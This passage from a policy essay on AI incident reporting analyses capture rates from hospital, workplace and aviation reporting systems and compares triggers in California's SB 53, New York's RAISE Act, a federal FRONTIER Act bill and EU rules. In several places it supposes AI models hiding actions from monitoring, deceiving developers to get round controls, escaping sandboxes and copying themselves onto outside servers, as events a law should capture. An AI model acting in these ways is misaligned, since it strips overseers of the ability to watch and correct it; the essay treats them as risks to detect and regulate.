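Each *P* is the share of events that get through a step, out of those that got through the step before. Suppose 100 reportable events happen. The companies detect half of them, recognise 60 percent of the detected events as reportable, and send reports on 70 percent of those:

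100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21

The capture rate is 21 percent, although no single step lost more than half of the events.

Heavier fines for concealment would mainly raise the share of recognised incidents that companies report. Even if companies reported all of them, the authority would receive only 30 reports from 100 events, because nobody had recognised the other 70 as reportable. Monitoring that raised detection from 50 to 80 percent would produce about 34 reports, even if companies were no more honest than before. A legislature that wants more reports therefore needs to know how many events go undetected, how many are detected but not recognised as reportable, and how many are recognised but not reported.

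| Step | What can go wrong | Legal tools that help |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody is watching, or the model hides what it did | Duties to monitor and keep logs; channels for outsiders to report |
| Recognition | Staff see the event but think it is routine | Clear definitions, lists of examples, training |
| Notification | The company or its staff fear fines, lawsuits or bad press | Penalties for silence, whistleblower protection, confidentiality, immunity |
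| Triage | An urgent report waits behind trivial ones | Grades of severity; officials who understand the technology |
| Investigation | The company blames one engineer and stops there | Duties to preserve evidence; an investigator with access to it |
| Correction | The promised fix never happens | Follow-up inspections and orders with deadlines |
| Warning | Other companies never hear about the weakness | Publication, or confidential sharing between companies |

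The monitoring and logging duties in the first row are organisational standards. A law that requires reports but not monitoring lets the company decide how hard to look for incidents, and a company that expects its reports to cause it trouble has a reason not to look hard.

### How many events the authorities hear about

To measure what share of harms a reporting system captures, researchers need a second record of the same events, such as hospital patients' medical records. For the 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harms in the records of a national sample of 780 Medicare patients from October 2008, then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those harms. Every hospital in the review had a reporting system, but the systems had captured only an estimated 14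 percent of the harms.

According to hospital administrators, staff had not perceived 61 percent of the harms as reportable, which accounts for most of the underreporting. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported* notes that staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events, those that ended in permanent disability or death.

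Even fewer reports reached state governments. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* estimated that 60 percent of the harms happened in states with a reporting system, but that only 12 percent had to be reported, because the states required reports of only certain events. Hospitals reported 1 percent of the harms, or roughly one in twelve of those they were required to report. Their internal systems had missed most of the other reportable events, so HHS OIG blamed failure to identify events more than concealment.

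The HHS inspector general repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the review covered 266 harms at 154 hospitals. The hospitals had captured 94 of them (35 percent) and missed 49 percent. The inspector general could not classify the rest.

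This figure is much higher than 14 percent, but the new study counted more ways of capturing a harm. Reviews of medical records and real-time monitoring of patients had flagged most of the 94 events, so the increase doesn't show that staff had become much better at reporting. The result is still encouraging for AI, because a developer can search its logs automatically and does not have to rely on engineers to report problems voluntarily.

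Hospitals in the newer sample also failed to make some required reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and that hospitals had reported five. The numbers are small, but the hospitals had already recorded these events in their own systems.

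Severe workplace injuries may go unreported even though they should be much easier to detect, since an employer can hardly miss an amputation. Since January 2015, OSHA has required employers to report every work-related amputation, loss of an eye and admission to hospital. David Michaels, who ran the agency at the time, reviewed the first year in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016). Employers had sent 10,388 reports, but he believed that perhaps half or more of the severe injuries were missing. Many small employers seemed not to know about the rule, and others had decided that they risked little by not reporting.

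Later checks supported this estimate. A 2018 audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program*, cites a Massachusetts study that found 120 serious amputations in workers' compensation claims, of which employers had reported 38 to OSHA. The auditors also examined 21 late reports and found that OSHA staff had not followed their own guidance and should have imposed penalties in 17 of them.

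The most informative check on employers' reports comes from Michigan, where hospitals must also report work-related admissions to the state. *Evaluation of the Characteristics of Workers Injured on the Job Requiring Hospitalization* (Rosenman, Reilly and Wang, 2022) matches the two sets of reports for 2016 to 2018. Employers reported 1,260 workers and hospitals reported 2,238. Together the reports covered 2,887 different workers, of whom employers had reported 43.6 percent.

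The real share was probably lower, because some injured workers would have been missing from both lists. Statisticians can estimate how many from the overlap, a method called capture-recapture that biologists use to count wild animals. The figures imply that 611 workers were on both lists, so employers had reported about 27 percent of the workers on the hospitals' list. If they reported the same share of all such workers, the true total was

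1,260 ÷ (611 ÷ 2,238) ≈ 4,600

This is about 1,700 more than the two lists contained together, and that difference is in the middle of Rosenman and colleagues' range of 1,505 to 1,953. With this total, the employers' capture rate falls from 44 percent to about 27 percent. The method assumes that the two lists miss workers independently. If they tended to miss the same people, the total would be higher. An AI regulator could make the same calculation with developers' reports and reports from employees or outside researchers, though with a handful of events a year the estimate would be very rough.

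In Michigan, companies with at least 250 employees reported 68 percent of the known cases, compared with 33 percent for those with ten or fewer. Frontier developers have lawyers who know about the reporting rules, so their reporting rate should be closer to that of the larger companies. But AI incidents are much harder to recognise than a worker's stay in hospital.

Reporting systems can capture a large share of incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Several groups can report the same collision. Air traffic staff, for example, supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent. It also helps that a bird strike is easy to define.

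### Confidentiality and immunity

Sometimes only the person who made a mistake knows about it, and that person may lose a job or a licence by admitting it. A legislature can offer confidentiality, where the recipient knows who sent the report but does not reveal their identity, or immunity, which limits punishment for what the person reports. Confidentiality is usually more useful than full anonymity because an investigator can ask the reporter questions.

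NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System offers both. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

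NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details before a report enters the database. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no violation in the past five years.

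Until 2001, air traffic controllers in Denmark risked prosecution for mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law that year made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected people who reported promptly from punishment, with exceptions for accidents and for serious misconduct such as sabotage. It penalised people who failed to report and officials who leaked a report. In the first year, reports to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, rose from about 15 to more than 900. The law introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so the figures can't separate their effects.

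These protections are hard to transfer to AI because they cover individuals, while the AI laws place the reporting duty on companies. Protecting an engineer who admits to leaving a connection open would make sense for the same reasons as in aviation. Immunity for the company would be much harder to justify, since it could then run a sandbox carelessly and avoid punishment by reporting each escape. A narrower rule could stop the authority from using the report as evidence but still let it penalise whatever its own inspectors found.

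Removing names from incident reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written any given report to NASA's aviation safety system, but there are only five to eight large AI developers, so a description of the model and its abilities may be enough to identify the company.

Confidentiality also conflicts with holding companies publicly responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because each goal favours a different design. One solution is to run separate systems. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, alongside its enforcement powers.

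### When a rise in reports is good news

Nobody supposes that Danish air traffic became 60 times more dangerous in 2001. The number of reports rose because people were sending in events that they would previously have kept quiet about. In the earlier example, suppose that events fell from 100 to 80 while better monitoring raised detection from 50 to 80 percent:

80 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 27

Reports would rise from 21 to 27 even though the danger had fallen, and a minister who judged the regime by the number of reports would conclude that it was failing. Mistaking a fall in reports for success would be more dangerous. If models became better at hiding what they did, detection would fall, and the authority would receive fewer reports as the risk grew.

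An authority therefore needs to measure separately how well developers detect escapes. Developers could stage fake escapes without telling the monitoring staff and count how many the staff caught. The fraction caught would directly estimate P(detected), at least for the kinds of escape they staged.

Even a complete count of events can mislead if the number of opportunities for them is unknown. Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives a month of automatic tracking data on how often two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground at certain airports. Atlanta had 21 such events and Memphis had five. But Atlanta had 253,360 encounters between aircraft and Memphis only 16,433, so the rate in Memphis was nearly four times as high. To compare escapes at two AI developers, an AI authority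 would similarly need to know how many tests each had run.

### Emergency response

A report can prevent harm by helping people limit damage still under way, by teaching companies how to avoid a repeat, or by making them more careful because they fear exposure. The best evidence on limiting damage comes from data breaches. A thief who steals a million identity numbers may take months to use them, so people who hear about the theft in time can freeze their credit or close accounts.

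In 2003, American states began requiring companies to notify people affected by data breaches, and 45 states had such laws by the end of 2009. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different adoption dates to compare identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each law, controlling for fixed differences between states and for national trends. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

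The estimate covers two effects that the study could not fully separate. Notified consumers may have protected themselves, and companies may have improved their security to avoid sending notices. The complaints data also omit the many victims who never complain. A notice may prompt someone to discover and report a theft that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would make the laws seem less effective than they are.

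In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) studied the laws' provisions separately over about twenty years. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier complaint rates had followed a similar path. Basic notification duties reduced identity theft reports by only about 3 to 5 percent. Provisions that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10 percent, as did provisions covering encrypted data.

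Requiring companies to disclose breaches they judged low-risk was associated with a rise of about 5 percent in complaints. People who receive too many pointless warnings may start ignoring the serious ones, a danger Romanosky and colleagues also raised. But the additional notices could have led more people to complain without any increase in harm, so this result is weaker evidence of harm than it appears.

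The finding about regulators matters most for AI because the frontier laws send reports to an authority, not to the public. Kesari argues that regulators help by investigating breaches and recovering money for consumers. But the states that added a duty to notify regulators may already have had more active regulators. If so, a similar clause would achieve less in a state with no staff to read the reports.

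How much emergency response can reduce harm from AI depends on how quickly the harm happens. If an AI agent has broken into a company's servers, the company can change its passwords and shut the agent out, and an early report could prevent days of damage. If a model has already given someone working instructions for a biological weapon, a report might help the police find that person, but nobody can take the instructions back.

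### Learning from reports

In 2015, OSHA staff in Atlanta learned from injury reports that many supermarket and restaurant workers were losing fingertips to food slicers, a pattern that no single employer could have seen. They sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. Michaels presents this as a success, and it is a sensible use of the reports, but the review does not measure whether fewer workers lost fingertips afterwards.

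*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies from health care. Eight of them compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' records. Together, these eight gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better, but reporting did find different problems. In an Australian intensive care unit, staff reported near misses and faulty equipment that were missing from the medical records, while the records showed infections and untreated pain that staff had not reported.

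The other 35 studies looked at what hospitals did with the reports. Many hospitals had changed a procedure, such as requiring two people to check a medicine before dispensing it. Some recorded fewer errors afterwards, but Stavropoulou and colleagues found little evidence overall that patients were better off or that the management problems behind the errors had changed.

Even some of the favourable results are hard to interpret. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its incident reports to identify when violence and self-harm were most common, then changed its staffing and added therapy groups. Reported incidents fell significantly over two years. Safety may well have improved, but a hospital that measures success by the number of reports cannot easily tell whether patients are safer or staff have grown tired of reporting.

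Health services have also received reports faster than anyone could use them. The national system in England received 612,414 in six months, of which about 1 percent involved severe harm or death. One estimate put the staff time spent on the forms at the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees. An AI authority will probably receive so few reports that it can investigate each one properly but may struggle to find patterns.

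Hospitals investigate only some of the events they capture. In the inspector general's 2008 sample, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 harms that staff had reported and changed a policy after five (Levy, 2012, *Tracking Adverse Events*). At the 14 percent capture rate, that is about ten investigations and fewer than two policy changes for every 100 harms. In the 2018 sample, hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured harms for which there was enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

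Not every harm needs a new policy, and one good change can prevent many harms, but the national results are discouraging. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 27 percent of hospitalised Medicare patients experienced harm in October 2008 and 25 percent did ten years later. There is no comparison group to show what the rate would have been without the reporting systems, but they clearly did not make hospital care safe.

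OSHA also had trouble getting hazards corrected. It responded to 62 percent of the first year's reports by asking employers to investigate themselves and propose a remedy. Department of Labor auditors later estimated that in 87 percent of employer investigations, OSHA either had not recorded a justification for letting the employer investigate or had closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard was gone. In Michigan, Rosenman and colleagues found that the hazard was still present in 246 of 465 inspections that followed a worker's admission to hospital. In one case, inspectors came 181 days after a roofer fell 22 feet onto a driveway and found that the company still had no proper fall protection.

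These employers had detected the injury and the state knew about it, but more than half had not removed the cause. An AI developer that reports an escape could similarly describe a convincing remedy but never carry it out if no one checks.

### Near misses and the Washington collision

Airlines are often the model for learning from incidents, and some evidence supports this. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007, using a statistical model that compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warnings of danger.

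One explanation is that people tend to treat a near miss as a success. A pilot who lands too fast but stops just before the end of the runway may count it as a successful landing. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines crew made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. Similar approaches had worked before, but this time the aircraft went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Madsen and colleagues cite this as a case in which a risky practice had come to seem normal because nothing bad had happened before.

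AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a model tries to leave its sandbox and fails because every connection is closed, the team may record only that the sandbox worked. But the team has also learned that the model tries to get out, which matters because the next sandbox may have a gap. The airline study suggests that a developer is less likely to learn from such an event unless someone points out how it could have ended.

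Thousands of reports may not be enough to prevent an accident. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB later found 15,214 records of commercial aircraft and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time.

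According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, investigators told the NTSB's board that the FAA had mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule, so it missed the growing danger of a collision. Managers had also often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time, and had ignored warnings from local controllers.

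More reporting would probably not have prevented this accident, because the FAA already had the reports but did not analyse them together. A state that receives AI incident reports but employs nobody to compare them might likewise not notice a hazard until it causes an accident.

### Deterrence by exposure

Publicity can make companies safer even if nobody learns anything technical from it. In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this cut-off to study the effect of publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first, so any difference in how neighbouring workplaces behaved afterwards should mostly reflect the publicity.

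Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that an OSHA press release about one workplace led to 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections for the same reduction. Injuries also fell. Johnson said in a 2022 presentation that the effect was larger in places with strong local newspapers and much larger where more workers belonged to unions, which suggests that employers worried about their workers' reactions.

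This is some of the strongest evidence that publicity changes behaviour, but OSHA was publicising violations that its inspectors had found, not incidents that companies had reported. A company may be able to avoid bad publicity about an incident by not reporting it, but it cannot hide a violation that an inspector has already found. Suppose that publicising AI incident reports made developers more careful, so that events fell from 100 to 80, but also made them reluctant to report, so that P(sent) fell from 0.7 to 0.4. The authority would receive about ten reports instead of 21. Events would appear to have halved when they had fallen by only 20 percent, and the authority would have lost half of its information.

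The evidence from data breaches gives less support to deterrence. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, an American home improvement chain that lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. They compared 188 shops within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with 114 that were further away, reasoning that angry customers could easily switch only where a Lowe's was nearby. They found no sign that the shops near a Lowe's lost sales in the 11 weeks after the disclosure.

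The study is less conclusive than its title suggests. Given the published margins of error, its sales estimate could not rule out a fall of about 15 percent, though the customer-visit figures make a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The study would also miss any loss that affected both groups of shops equally. Still, if one of the largest retail breaches on record did not visibly drive customers to a competitor three miles away, fear of losing customers is probably not a strong reason for most companies to invest in security.

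Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed notification laws. Breach counts are an unreliable measure, because companies disclose more breaches once the law requires it, which could hide a real fall. But the study also found no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term, which is hard to reconcile with the modest benefits that Romanosky and colleagues and Kesari found. On balance, these laws seem to have had a small effect at best, more because people protected themselves than because companies were frightened into taking more care.

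Publicity appears to work when the people who see it can act on it. Unionised workers could put pressure on an employer, but most of Home Depot's customers kept shopping there. AI developers compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care deeply about safety, so publicity might affect developers more through their staff than through their customers. An authority could get some of this benefit without discouraging reports by publicising inspection findings and any failure to report, while keeping candid accounts of near misses confidential.

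### Public databases of AI incidents

Several private groups collect reports of AI incidents but have no legal power to demand them. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. They accept submissions from the public, check them and publish the results. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches news coverage for incidents.

These collections can show that a kind of failure has happened at least once, and sometimes that it keeps happening in different places. This helps people who write lists of reportable events or design safety tests. A journalist or legislator can also use a documented case to answer a company that calls a risk purely theoretical.

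Incident databases cannot show how common any failure is. An incident is recorded only if someone outside the company learns of it and submits it or writes about it, and nobody knows what share of incidents gets recorded. A rise in entries could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are covering it. The databases cover events inside a developer's laboratory especially poorly. If a sandbox stops an AI system from escaping, there is no victim to complain, and outsiders will hear of it only if the company or an employee tells them.

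The entries also rarely explain why something happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. It also notes that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. It contrasts the databases with an American directory of dam incidents, which draws on several federal programmes, professional organisations and dam engineers. An outsider can record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but only the developer has the logs, the training history and the results of earlier tests.

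A public database could still help an authority test how well its own reporting system works. Officials could check whether the developer had reported each serious incident in the database. If many had not been reported, officials would know that companies were failing to recognise or report even public incidents, and could expect a smaller share of hidden ones to be reported.

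## How to decide which events must be reported

The AI laws and bills set different reporting deadlines, but they differ more importantly in which events must be reported, and especially in whether someone has to be hurt first. These reporting triggers matter more because they can exclude an event altogether, while a deadline only affects how soon the report arrives.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights in March. In September, a criminal group uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. A legislature has to settle six points before the developer can know whether and when to report the theft.

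A reporting rule has to list the kinds of event that count, such as unauthorised copying of a model's weights. It may also set a minimum severity, such as a death or a certain amount of damage. If so, it has to specify the causal link between the event and the harm, which could be as strict as "caused" or as loose as "indirectly led to". The rule must also specify how much the developer has to know before a report is due, because a company may suspect a theft for weeks before confirming it. Finally, it has to set a deadline and specify who reports, which could be the developer, an affected organisation such as a hospital, or both.

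If the trigger lists the theft and sets no minimum severity, the developer reports in March, when the police may still be able to find the thief. If the trigger also requires a death, the developer does not have to report until September, when the weights may already be on thousands of computers. Even then, it has to report only if it hears about the death and connects the attack to its own model.

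Each added condition also reduces the number of reports. Suppose that developers detect 20 thefts of weights, that a quarter of the thefts lead to an injury, and that developers can trace half of those injuries back to the theft:

20 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5

A rule that required reports only of thefts that caused an injury would produce two or three reports instead of 20. The thefts that injured no one might have exposed much the same security gaps.

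### What counts under SB 53

AGORA's copy of California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Only the fourth can occur without anyone being harmed.

| Event | Does there have to be harm? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, apparently more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
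| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The statute refers only to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so a court could decide that a smaller harm of the same kind is enough. But requiring harm on the larger scale is the more natural reading, because the definition of catastrophic risk contains those figures.

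This leaves a wide gap. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, copies itself onto rented servers and disrupts businesses, causing $900 million of damage but no injuries. The loss-of-control category does not apply because nobody was hurt, and the damage is below the figure for a catastrophe. The developer would not have to report the escape unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes. However, the developer would have to report a loss of control that injured one person, even if the injury was minor.

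The injury condition also weakens the law's emergency provision. A developer has 15 days to report most incidents, but only 24 hours if it finds that an incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and the loss-of-control category does not cover a model that has escaped and is about to shut down a hospital's ventilators but has not yet hurt anyone. A conscientious company would call the police anyway, but an emergency provision should require it to.

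The 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police, and the ordinary report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. That report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company may amend the report later but does not have to, so California could receive a compliant report and never learn what caused the incident.

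Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. From 2027, the Office must publish anonymised, combined figures every year. Because the reporting trigger is so narrow, these figures could well be zero for some time even if developers have many serious failures.

### How the other laws and bills compare

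The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that two House members introduced in July 2026, copies California's four categories but removes most of the injury condition. Unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control count as critical safety incidents regardless of the consequences. A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of the four categories require no harm. The bill's emergency provision therefore works better than California's, because an escaped model that has not yet hurt anyone would already count as a critical safety incident.

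The bill is not law. In November, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version, but the full text had not been released as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version is therefore the latest complete text.

| Law or bill | Events that count | Deadline for the first report |
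|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The four categories above | 15 days from "discovering" the incident; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious damage to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |
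| Article 73, EU AI Act | Much the same harms as in the Code, but no separate category for cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | California's four, with no injury needed for access to weights or loss of control | 72 hours from "a reasonable belief"; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

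The states also differ in who must report. A company with a very large model and little revenue would have to report in California and New York but not in Illinois.

The EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and the shortest is for damage to infrastructure, where an authority may still be able to stop a failure from spreading. The deadline is longer for a death than for a stolen model, which makes sense because an authority can do more about a recent theft than about a death. Kodama and Chen write that a company must send an interim report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must give the AI Office details that California's short form leaves out, including a root cause analysis, the chain of events and the corrective measures.

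The EU's causation test is also looser. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a listed harm. If a hospital's AI tool misread a scan and a doctor relied on it, the patient's injury could still count, even though a human made the final decision. California requires that a loss of control "caused" the injury or that unauthorised access "resulted in" it, so a lawyer could more easily argue that somebody else was responsible.

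Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a federal bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity. Reportable events include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, even if it fails, and evidence that a model could attack critical infrastructure or speed up the development of more powerful AI. A developer could therefore have to report a capability it found in a test, even if the model had never used it against anyone. The bill would let the Department of Commerce decide which models are covered based on their capabilities rather than training compute.

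The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Representative Ted Lieu in July 2026, is much narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would give companies 15 days to report but cover only systems they offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

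New York came close to requiring developers to report a broad range of precursors to harm. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 covered the escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This condition would have excluded trivial faults while still requiring reports before anyone was hurt, although developers and officials would surely have disagreed about what it meant. The final law is much closer to California's.

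### Deception and escape during tests

SB 53 excludes deception that happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the U.S. House of Representatives bill has almost the same exclusion. There is good reason for this, because a developer that had to report each case of deception in these tests as a safety incident might run fewer tests or make them easier to pass. For example, a developer might give a model a secret goal and a fake monitoring program to see whether it would switch the program off. If it did, the test would have worked as intended.

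Read plainly, the exclusion covers only behavior that a test was designed to elicit. Suppose a developer tests how well a model can hack, and the model hides some of its actions from the monitoring system. The developer designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion would not apply. The deception would count if it also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could reply that any test of dangerous abilities invites models to misbehave, but excluding the deception on that ground would stretch the words "this behavior" a long way.

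Requiring developers to write down, before a test begins, which behaviour they are trying to elicit would help prevent a company from deciding after an embarrassing result that it had been testing for deception. A result properly excluded from incident reporting may still be important. If a model defeats its monitoring in every test, the developer has learned something alarming about its safeguards, but under SB 53 that result would appear at most in a summary of risk assessments.

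American nuclear regulation distinguishes more carefully between planned and unplanned events. A plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when its protection system shuts down a running reactor, unless the shutdown results from and is part of a planned sequence during testing or operation. The plant must therefore report an unplanned shutdown even if a test caused it.

Applied to AI, the same rule would exempt events the developer had planned to provoke inside the sandbox and require reports of anything outside the plan, such as a connection to another company's server. The Kill Switch Act would exempt both, because it excludes everything that happens in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

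### How much a company has to know

SB 53's reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, but the law does not define discovery. Different interpretations can move the deadline by weeks. Suppose a monitoring program raises an alert on 1 June, an engineer finds log entries on 3 June that strongly suggest a model reached an outside server, and a forensic team confirms it on 10 June.

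If a 72-hour deadline ran from the first suspicion, the report would be due on 4 June. If it ran from a reasonable belief, the report would be due on 6 June. A developer that had 15 days from discovery, and took discovery to mean confirmation, would have until 25 June, 21 days after the earliest date. The longer deadline accounts for only 12 of those days, and the higher standard of knowledge accounts for the other nine.

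A standard based on confirmation also gives a company some reason to investigate slowly. An executive who does not want to report an incident before a product launch can put off the deadline by asking for one more analysis. Under a reasonable-belief test, the deadline keeps running while the analysis continues. The FRONTIER Act uses this test, and its 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

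Under Victoria's child protection scheme, an allegation is reportable if it gives someone a reasonable belief that a worker or volunteer has committed reportable conduct, such as abuse, or misconduct that may involve reportable conduct. A reasonable belief needs more than a hunch but much less than proof, and a credible account from one child could be enough. The head of the organisation must notify the regulator within three business days of learning of the allegation, then provide more detail within 30 days.

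Two features of this scheme would be useful in AI. The person who forms the belief does not have to be in charge, so a senior manager can't block an allegation by refusing to believe it. The organisation also gives its initial notice before it investigates, and can later report that it found nothing. An AI law could similarly make an engineer's reasonable belief enough to require a report, and give the company a short period to submit it. The AI statutes mostly refer to what "the developer" discovers, which leaves open whether a company has discovered something when one engineer knows it, or only when its lawyers do.

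Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, how much evidence of a causal link triggers a report depends on the harm. For most serious incidents, a provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days of becoming aware. The lower standard for deaths is sensible because delay does more harm when people are dying, while a false alarm is about equally burdensome for any kind of incident.

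A lower standard of evidence for reporting produces more false alarms. If a company's monitoring raises 200 alerts a year and five turn out to be real, a duty to report every suspicion would generate 195 mistaken reports. Nuclear plants deal with a smaller version of this problem by retracting notifications when further analysis shows that the event did not meet the reporting criteria. Retraction is a simple solution, provided that the authority does not treat it as an admission of incompetence.

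### Nuclear notifications and chemical tiers

The NRC sets deadlines of one, four or eight hours for immediate notifications, depending on urgency. A plant must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report events such as an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor or the start of a shutdown required by its operating limits. Events with an eight-hour deadline include seriously degraded safety barriers and conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working. For many of these events, the plant must also send a written report within 60 days, including the causes.

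These events must be reported even if nobody is hurt. In an unplanned shutdown, the safety system may have worked perfectly, but the NRC still requires a report because the system was needed. The same reasoning would apply when a sandbox blocks an AI model's attempt to escape.

The eight-hour rule also covers events that nobody has thought of, by naming the functions that a plant must always be able to perform, such as shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat and controlling the release of radioactive material. The operator must report any condition that could have prevented one of these functions, whatever its cause. An AI law could name functions such as containing a model under test, monitoring it and shutting it down. A developer would then have to report a day-long failure of its monitoring system even if no model misbehaved that day. SB 53's list of outcomes includes nothing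 like this.

Nuclear engineers have a more settled idea of what "could have prevented" means because they have analysed each safety system in advance. An AI developer might struggle to say which of its safeguards are essential, so a function-based trigger would depend heavily on the quality of the developer's own safety plan.

The oil and chemical industries have a voluntary standard for sorting process safety events into tiers and counting them at refineries and petrochemical plants. The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, first published the standard, Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754), in 2010. American accident investigators had called for better indicators of process safety after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

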